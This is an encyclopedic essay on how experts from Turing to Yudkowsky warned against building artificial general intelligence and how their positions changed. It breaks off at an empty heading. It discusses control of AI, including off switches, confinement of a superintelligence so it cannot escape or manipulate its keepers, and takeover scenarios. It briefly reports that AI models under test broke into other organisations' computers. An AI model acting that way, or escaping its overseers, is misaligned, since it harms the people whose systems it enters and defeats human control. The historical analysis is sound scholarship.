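# Expert warnings against building artificial general intelligence, and how stated positions changed

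## What AGI is, and what a warning against it can say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Several large technology companies say they aim to build it. Since the 1950s, some experts have warned that such machines could do great harm, and a few have argued that nobody should build them. Some people who voiced these fears later founded the companies now pursuing AGI, while some researchers whose methods those companies use came to oppose building it.

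People who argue about AGI often have different machines in mind, and a "warning against AGI" can mean any of several claims that do not imply one another. This makes it hard to work out who changed their mind, and about what.

### Two definitions, two machines

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997 and has never had a fixed meaning. Probably the most influential definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI by the work it can do: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

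In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead define AGI by its abilities, as an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. To score systems against that standard, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. From it they took ten domains, such as working memory, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and still know it later. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out economic value because they wanted to measure what educated people can commonly do rather than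 the specialised know-how of the professions.

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that beat most accountants, programmers and translators at their jobs, but forgot what it learned from one day to the next and relied on its users for notes, would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but could not score above 90% on the cognitive test. A system with the all-round abilities of one bright graduate and no professional training would pass the cognitive test but be unable to do most skilled jobs. So a person who says "we must not build AGI", meaning a machine that replaces most workers, might agree about every actual machine with a person who says "we should build AGI", meaning the artificial graduate.

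METR's *AGI*, a short survey from an organisation that tests AI systems, lists other definitions, including one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires economic growth of 10% a year. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives the company's second definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser attributes part of the confusion to people mixing up breadth and level of ability. He points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use the term AGI to mean something far above human level.

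In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, as he told Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring success, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

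Better tests would probably not have settled the disagreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks against six approaches to defining the term. The claim held only under the approach based on task performance. It failed under three others, could not be decided under the economic approach without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and got no yes-or-no answer under the last. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the answer depends on the definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain that the disagreement persists because each definition contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having.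 OpenAI's definition, for instance, gives less weight to work without economic value.

Shifts in the meaning of "AGI" make it harder to trace how people's views changed. Someone who favoured "AGI" in 2015 and opposed "AGI" in 2025 may have changed their mind, or may have kept the same view while the term's meaning changed.

### Beyond AGI

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though speakers again differ on how far above people it must be. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill of September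 2026 from the American lawmakers Sanders and Casar, uses a much lower one. Their summary applies the word to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but nearly everyone else calls a machine that merely matches people AGI.

The words "match or" in the bill make a large practical difference. Someone who wants AGI but fears superintelligence could sign the petition but would have to oppose the bill. The distinction is easy to lose in news reports. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the ban would cover systems that exceed human ability. A critic in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) complained that the bill would cover even less capable systems, since its sponsors say AI already in use has the traits it would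 ban.

In many of the warnings, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in 2001. The main worry is that if machines took over AI research, their abilities might grow faster than anyone could study their safety or adapt to them.

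How fast AI improves depends on the shape of its growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger possibility, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the system improves. If the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would mathematically fit within two years. No physical process does this, and shortages of some kind would eventually flatten the curve. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

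AI companies also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that by that standard "we are not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has reported "early signs" of it in current systems.

### The companies, and where AI stands

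A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The five companies that matter most to this history either are frontier labs or have tried to become one.

| Year | Company | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind (part of Google since 2014) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others |
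| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff |
| 2023 | xAI | Elon Musk and others |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy |

Musk and Sutskever each appear twice, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The last four companies are closely connected, so their founders' opinions are not four independent assessments of the same evidence.

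By December 2026 the leading models work as agents that can pursue a given goal for hours, writing and running code and operating a computer. Anthropic estimates that its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and twelve hours two years later. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software, though people were still much better at choosing which goals to pursue. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, as relayed by AGI Society, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The models' abilities remain uneven. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*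 (2026) reported that Astra could handle about twelve hours of work unaided at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. There are also now concrete cases behind the old worry about control. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

### Six positions

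What people have said against AGI falls into six positions. The examples are invented.

| Position | The claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of danger | AGI could do great harm. | "A machine that outthinks us might end up running our affairs." |
| Refusal | Nobody should ever build AGI. | "Some inventions should stay on paper for good, and this is one of them." |
| Conditional halt | Nobody should build AGI until a stated condition holds. | "No one should train such a system before its makers can prove that they can switch it off." |
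| Pacing | We should build AGI, but more slowly than competition would dictate. | "Let us get there in twenty years and not in five." |
| Abstention | A conscientious researcher should not take part, whatever others do. | "They will manage without me, and I still won't do it." |
| Wrong-goal objection | AGI is too ill-defined or too narrow an aim to guide research, dangerous or not. | "Tell me which disease you want to cure; 'general intelligence' isn't a research plan." |

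A warning that AGI is dangerous doesn't settle whether to build it, so it is compatible with any of the other five, and also with building at full speed. Alan Turing gave only this kind of warning in 1951, when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. A founder can believe that AGI might kill everyone and still conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do, which is the build-first argument. So a long list of experts who have called AGI dangerous is weak evidence of how many oppose building it.

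Refusal, conditional halt and pacing are competing answers to the question of whether the work should go ahead now. Nobody can consistently give two of these answers about the same system at the same time, but people do give different answers about different systems. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, which is refusal, and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules, which is a conditional halt. A person might also favour pacing now and a halt later if a test goes badly.

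In practice, the lines between refusal, a conditional halt and pacing are blurry. The Future of Life Institute's petition calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. This is a conditional halt, but its length would depend on who judged whether the consensus was broad enough. Strict judges might never lift it, which would make it indistinguishable from refusal, while lenient ones might end it within the year. Pacing is also vague, because a call to slow down commits the speaker to very little unless it specifies a speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for pacing when he said in September 2026 that the industry needed to slow its work, and the companies could go on training models while they argued over how much to slow down.

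Someone can accept refusal, the view that the world should not build AGI, without accepting abstention, the view that a conscientious person should not help build it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill while employed at those companies, Cappelletti reported. They want the law to forbid superintelligence but have not concluded that they must resign in the meantime. Someone else might resign and have no opinion about the law. Abstention fits poorly with pacing, the view that the world should build AGI slowly, because the work would be left to less conscientious people.

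Critics who say AGI is the wrong goal can't consistently argue for pacing, which accepts that goal. They can easily combine their objection with a warning, because companies can do plenty of damage pursuing a muddled aim. The objection fits less well with refusal or a halt, because a ban has to specify what it forbids, and a critic who thinks nobody can define AGI will have trouble drafting one.

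All six are stated positions, meaning what a person or organisation says in public or on the record. Private beliefs may differ from these statements, and so may conduct, as the two employees show.

The experts on this question are AI researchers, people who have led AI organisations, and scholars who have written about it at length. The researchers know the methods, the leaders know the plans, and the scholars, mostly philosophers, have often examined the arguments more closely than either. None of this makes them good at forecasting, and the leaders have money at stake. As Aguilera Briones fairly says of definitions, a profitable claim may well be true, but its author is not an independent judge. The same applies to opinions. Counting only experts also limits what petitions can prove, because the names of the signatories then matter far more than the total. The Future of Life Institute's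 statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, as well as religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

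## Early warnings, 1950 to 2013: danger foreseen and refusal urged

The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all wrote that thinking machines could be dangerous. People looking for early opponents of AGI usually start with them, but in the texts usually quoted, none of them asked anyone to stop building such machines, and Good wanted them built quickly.

### Turing's two broadcasts

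Alan Turing spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a Manchester discussion programme that year, he said that once machines had begun to think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. He compared this to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The Erewhonians had destroyed their machines to avoid being ruled by them, but Turing did not recommend doing the same. He expected opposition, partly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

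Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a lecture that the BBC first aired on 15 May, contains a second warning. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes an abridged version in which Turing says that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", and that this "new danger" can give us anxiety. Turing sounds much less alarmed in the full text, because he first remarks that pigs or rats might also supersede us one day and that nobody worries about it, then says that the danger from machines is closer and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. He ended the lecture by recommending trying to build a thinking machine, because it would help people find out how they themselves think.

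### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he gave a fuller argument than Turing had. He first disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, IBM's draughts-playing program could beat the man who had written it, so a machine could already escape its designer's control in one small area.

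Wiener then argued that an off switch is not enough, because a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compared its operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. People might likewise be able to stop a machine but not know when to do so until it is too late. This argument is a good answer to Turing's remark about cutting the power.

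The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's purpose. A bottle factory set to maximize output, he wrote, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the country, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He also doubted that greater intelligence would make the problem easier, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

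The post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI, rightly points out that these passages overlap strongly with later arguments. Wiener warned of danger, but his practical advice was modest and leaned only slightly towards pacing development. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers the better, and he asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead.

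Wiener had considered refusal earlier and decided against it. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948) that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints in part, he wrote that the founders of the field stood in a moral position that was "not very comfortable". They could not suppress the new techniques, he wrote, because suppression would only hand them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Wiener had stated the central premise of the build-first argument long before anyone founded an AI company, but he drew a different conclusion from it. He thought his colleagues should instead explain the work to the public and keep their own research as far as they could from war and exploitation. He abstained from weapons work, though not from work on learning machines, and in 1947 he publicly refused to send one of his papers to a researcher who wanted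 it for guided missiles.

### Good's reversal

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because it could design its own successors, it would set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

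People often quote only part of this passage. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* stops before the condition about docility, which makes Good look untroubled. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* includes both the condition and Good's next remark, that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat complains that writers usually leave out the opening sentence as well. Without that sentence, readers can easily mistake Good for an opponent of the machine, when in fact he wanted it soon and also saw that it might be hard to control.

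Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way to control it. If Wiener was right that subservience and intelligence conflict, the machine best able to give this advice would be the least likely to be docile. Good did not address this problem in the passage.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already predicted that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Much more money would then produce one with the intelligence of a baby, and a little more would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, because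 several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge. He proposed restricting who owned the machine but did not object to building it.

Late in life Good changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. According to Barrat, who received a copy from Good's assistant Leslie Pendleton, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

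Good's reversal is one of the earliest clear ones by a prominent thinker about AGI. The evidence is sound because the words are his own, but it consists of a few sentences in a document that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Good didn't explain what had changed his mind. He mentioned that he had written the original line during the Cold War. Barrat suggests that he had then hoped a machine would rescue the world from nuclear war, but this is an inference. Good no longer thought the machine would save people, but he didn't say they should refuse to build it, because he thought they were unable to refuse.

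### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came closer to urging refusal. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. To his dismay, people confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to discuss automated therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was partly a response to this.

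Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book as arguing that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of people and empathy with them. The argument's moral premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Its other premise is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, doubted that the moral premise was as simple as it sounded, because voting, for example, treats people as anonymous units, and that is a good thing.

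In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied the claim, which many readers attributed to him, that computers would never be very intelligent. He quoted his own book, where he had written that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might in principle become. He argued that a computer learns about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, perhaps even correct ones, but said that they "ought not be given such tasks".

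Weizenbaum's main example was therapy. He feared that a computer therapist would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he thought the damage to human culture would outweigh any cure. He drew a comparison with surgeons, who have to think of a patient as an object while cutting. Many of them, he observed, end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. In 1976 he had little evidence for his prediction about computer therapists beyond people's reactions to ELIZA.

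Weizenbaum also thought some research should not be done, and Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, summarises Weizenbaum's two tests for it. The first rules out work that should disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second rules out work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition. Buchanan objected that the second test would forbid research on energy, transport and almost anything else interesting enough to matter in the next century.

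The history of speech recognition supports both men. Weizenbaum predicted that governments would use it for snooping, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2015 described American intelligence programs that turn recorded speech into searchable text. The same technology also gives deaf people live captions. A test based only on irreversible side effects leaves out the captions, so it cannot show whether the research was a mistake.

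It is unclear how far Weizenbaum meant his refusal to bind other people. According to the abstract of RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, another review, the book makes the general claim that certain kinds of research ought not to be done. But Weizenbaum wrote that his judgements had moral force only for himself, and he asked other scientists to consult their own consciences. On that reading, he urged scientists to abstain from some research but left each of them to decide which. This did not reassure Buchanan, who wrote that since nobody knows what another person's conscience permits, we need not feel safer for knowing that someone has consulted it. He preferred Wiener's later advice to give people the work that belongs to people and computers the work that belongs to computers.

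### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and led Stanford's AI laboratory, strongly disliked Weizenbaum's book. In a draft review from March 1976, he said it supported the view that the scientific picture of the world is morally wrong, and complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them (McCarthy, 1976). Weizenbaum replied in April that McCarthy had misread his main points and had tried to discredit him by linking him to the political new left.

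McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) disputes the claim that different experience makes understanding impossible. He pointed to people who are both deaf and blind, who still develop views of the world much like everyone else's. The example is limited, because these people have human bodies and grow up among other humans. But it does show that a mind can learn about the world in an unusual way without becoming alien, so Weizenbaum needed more than a difference in upbringing to prove his case.

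McCarthy also asked, jokingly, how "a poor AI graduate student" could know in advance which research Weizenbaum would call obscene. His serious worry was about who would gain power if people accepted that some research was obscene. Someone would have to decide which research that was, and McCarthy thought that campaigners for technology assessment were already seeking the power to approve scientific work. Anyone who proposes restricting AGI must also say who would decide.

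McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on computer psychotherapy than they sounded, since both would have advised a hospital against using it in 1976. McCarthy thought work on it was premature until people understood mental processes better, and he knew of no program he would support. Weizenbaum thought such a program was wrong to build even if it worked. Their dispute was an early instance of the disagreement between halting work until certain conditions are met and refusing to do it at all, though it concerned a single use of computers.

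McCarthy withdrew his claim that science is the main source of knowledge, but conceded little else. Weizenbaum (1976) was still complaining in a message to Buchanan that September that McCarthy would not correct his review. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* was more generous, calling the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". McCarthy's complaint about the book's style has lasted, however. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) reread the book and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

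Weizenbaum was not writing specifically about AGI. A society could follow his advice about courts and clinics and still build AGI for use elsewhere. His test of irreversible and unforeseeable side effects would probably rule out AGI, but it also rules out speech recognition, so it is too broad to be much of a warning about AGI.

### Gubrud's arms race

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* to distinguish the machines that worried him from the narrow expert systems of the time. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Most later definitions have dropped the original reference to military operations.

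He wrote about war between states. He feared that advanced manufacturing and AI together would let a country build up its weapons so quickly that its rivals could no longer rely on deterrence and might be tempted to strike first. He looked to international arms control for a remedy. Very few people noticed the term, and others coined it independently around 2002.

Gubrud, who had warned of an arms race, has since campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, machines that choose whom to kill. The ban would not stop a civilian laboratory from building AGI. In a 2025 Wired profile by Steven Levy, he said that the idea he had named was now worth trillions of dollars, while he had neither money nor a job.

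### Joy's case for relinquishment

In 1993, before anyone had argued at length for giving up the technology altogether, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that this could not work. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that even governments terrified of superhuman machines would keep developing them, because the advantage of having them was so great that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else developed them first. He also quoted Good's passage, including its condition.

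Bill Joy argued for relinquishment anyway. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and was its chief scientist, so critics could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and gave him an early copy of a book about it. Joy found the forecast believable and was appalled by it. Wired published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000.

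1. By 2030, computers will be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is enough for robots as intelligent as people.
2. Intelligent robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) can all copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit.
3. Making them takes knowledge but no rare materials or large plants, so small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction.
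4. Defences will not keep up, and some, such as a nanotechnological shield, would be as dangerous as the threat.
5. Countries can give up a dangerous technology, as the United States gave up biological weapons.

Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted international verification, and he wanted scientists to swear not to work on weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop making reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. He went on working at Sun for three more years.

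Kurzweil accepted much of Joy's account of the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that a broad ban would deprive sick people of treatments, could be enforced only by a totalitarian state, and would drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it. He supported narrow bans, for instance on nanotechnological devices that could reproduce in the wild. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, because viruses copy themselves and defenders have still kept them down to a nuisance. The comparison is weakest for AGI, which could be cleverer than the people defending against it, while virus writers are not. In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil conceded that there could be no absolute protection against such an AI.

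John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked the people around the technology. They gave the example of genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until European consumers refused to eat them. They thought Joy's essay might help prevent what it described, making it a "self-unfulfilling prophecy". They also doubted that robots would soon rival people, because people learn from one another and robots had no social life to learn from.

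Later developments weakened both of their examples. Public resistance slowed the spread of genetically modified crops in Europe, but farmers worldwide planted about four times as much land with them in 2019 as in 2000. Language models trained on human writing have acquired much of what people teach one another, without any social life. But the general point, that forecasts should include how people will react, is still sound.

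Joy's premise about computing power has held up well. A single AI chip from 2023 can do roughly a million times as many calculations per second as a home computer from 2000, although at lower precision and for about the price of a car. His premise about copying partly holds for AI. Anyone who has a trained model's file can duplicate it, but each copy needs expensive hardware to run. Nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines. It is not yet clear whether defences can keep up.

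Joy's premise that knowledge alone would be enough has been wrong for the most capable AI so far. Training a frontier model takes data centres costing billions of dollars, which few companies can afford. This removes part of Joy's reason for fear. It also makes his remedy more practical than he had reason to expect, because inspectors can find a data centre but would have almost no chance of finding a few people building AGI in a garage. Joy's argument required the technology to be easy enough for small groups to misuse, yet hard enough to build that governments could enforce a ban, and his essay never really reconciled the two. The same problem may return if training becomes much cheaper, or if people can download very capable models.

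The weakest part of Joy's argument was his precedent, the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then ran a very large secret programme to make them. Joy did ask for verification, which that treaty lacked. Even so, biological weapons have doubtful military value and no commercial use, while AGI could bring profit and military advantage. Joy's essay gives no example of countries jointly giving up something they wanted that much.

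### Yampolskiy and the catalogue of remedies

In a paper for a 2011 conference, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that AGI research is unethical and that the law should restrict it, as it does human cloning and some experiments on people. He did not object to narrow AI, such as programs that sort mail or check spelling.

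He gave two reasons. The first was that a true AGI could solve any kind of problem and improve itself, so it would outcompete people at everything, making humanity unnecessary and therefore liable to extinction. The second was that it might be conscious, so experimenting on it could cause suffering. The first argument is incomplete, because being unnecessary would not by itself put humanity in danger. People keep many things they don't need, and a superior machine would endanger people only if it were hostile, or at least indifferent, to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were working in the same years on whether AGI would be either. The second argument doesn't depend on what the machine would do to people, but it rests on a possibility that nobody knew how to test. If taken seriously, it would also apply to any AI that might be conscious, however harmless.

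Yampolskiy proposed review boards to assess AI projects, modelled on the committees that approve medical research on people. He also prepared for the possibility that the boards would fail and somebody would build a superintelligent system. In a 2012 paper on what he called leakproofing, he discussed how to confine such a system so that it could not escape or manipulate its keepers.

He and Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, then surveyed the proposals for dealing with the risk. Their 2013 technical report, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", sorts the proposals by where the safeguard would be.

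| Where the safeguard is | Proposals |
|---|---|
| In society | Do nothing; bring AGI under existing laws and markets; regulate research; enhance human abilities; relinquish the technology |
| Around the machine | Confine it; have other AI systems police it |
| In the machine's design | Build it only to answer questions; give it human values, by programming or by learning; build a limited "nanny" to hold off anything stronger; prove its behaviour mathematically; give it weaknesses that people can exploit |

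One version of relinquishment would outlaw AGI itself, as Joy had wanted. The other would restrict hardware, and its most drastic supporter, the programmer Anthony Berglas, wanted to limit the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that both versions had the same difficulties as regulation, only worse. They could find no case in which people had permanently given up a general technology with many uses, and no theoretical reason to expect it in future. They therefore did not consider relinquishment viable, but they thought regulation was worth further study, though difficult.

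Yampolskiy had called AGI research unethical, and two years later he agreed in the survey that a permanent ban would not work. The two views are compatible, since one concerns what researchers ought to do and the other what governments could make them do. The review boards he proposed were not a permanent ban either. But anyone who held both views needed another plan for when the research went ahead, and most of the survey's proposals were about making AGI safe.

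## Not until it can be made safe: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American charity, published Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as a report. MIRI's founders had started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to build a superintelligence as fast as they could. Its main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later decided that nobody should build one until they knew how to make its goals safe, a conditional halt. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop that position, though by 2026 they disagreed sharply about how long to wait.

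### Yudkowsky's race

Yudkowsky was 20 and had never been to college when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a plan for building a self-improving AI with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. He proposed that volunteers around the world write an open-source AI, which would first help programmers find bugs. Companies would then pay to improve it until it could redesign itself.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to see AI built because he feared nanotechnology. He guessed that there was an even chance of molecular machines by 2010, and thought that a war fought with them could easily kill everyone. Bill Joy published much the same fear a few months later. Joy wanted people to give up all the dangerous technologies, whereas Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive first and protect people from the others.

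Yudkowsky expected governments to interfere and planned to evade them. If America banned AI research, the project could move to Australia or China, with backups stored in several countries, or go underground and have anonymous programmers send in encrypted code. In *Re: Singularity?*, a mailing-list message of August 1999, he had written that the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

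Yudkowsky did not worry about the AI itself, because he thought a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he reconstructed an argument he had used in 1997, which concluded that people should build a superintelligence whether or not life has a meaning. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one can't be a mistake. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, and a superintelligence could find it for them.

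The argument works only if any mind that discovered what was right would feel bound to do it, and Yudkowsky had not noticed he was assuming this. A machine might understand exactly what people mean by "right" without being motivated to do it.

### How he changed his mind

The change took about two years. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, discussed how to design a benevolent AI, but at first he treated this as insurance in case his moral theory was wrong. In a later essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that he gave up the open-source plan but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. When he had doubts, he went back over the usual arguments against relinquishment. He came to think that admitting his error gradually had been a trap, because after each small concession he could patch his reasons and keep the plan.

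Late in 2002 he gave up the plan as well. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he credited the insight that a superintelligence would steer the world towards whatever outcome best met its goal, and that few of the possible goals leave room for people. He concluded that his 1997 designs, if they had worked at all, would have killed everyone. He had also been comparing his project with its rivals, and he now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the most careful project in the world could be too careless. This is a direct reply to the build-first argument, which depends on comparing one builder with another.

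Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. But the documents from the time support the outline of his account. The plan of 2000 matches his later description of it, and on his website Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that he expected making AGI safe to take longer than building it. He therefore thought that a group that insisted on safety first would lose the race and that its work would probably affect nothing. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished AI, and that researchers had to put their rivals out of their minds to see the problem clearly. That explains why he would not rush, but it doesn't answer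 Legg's point. In 2008 Yudkowsky was restraining only his own institute, which still hoped to build a superintelligence. If Legg was right, stopping one project would save nobody unless the others stopped too. The institute did not make stopping all such projects its main aim until about fifteen years later.

### The argument and its weak points

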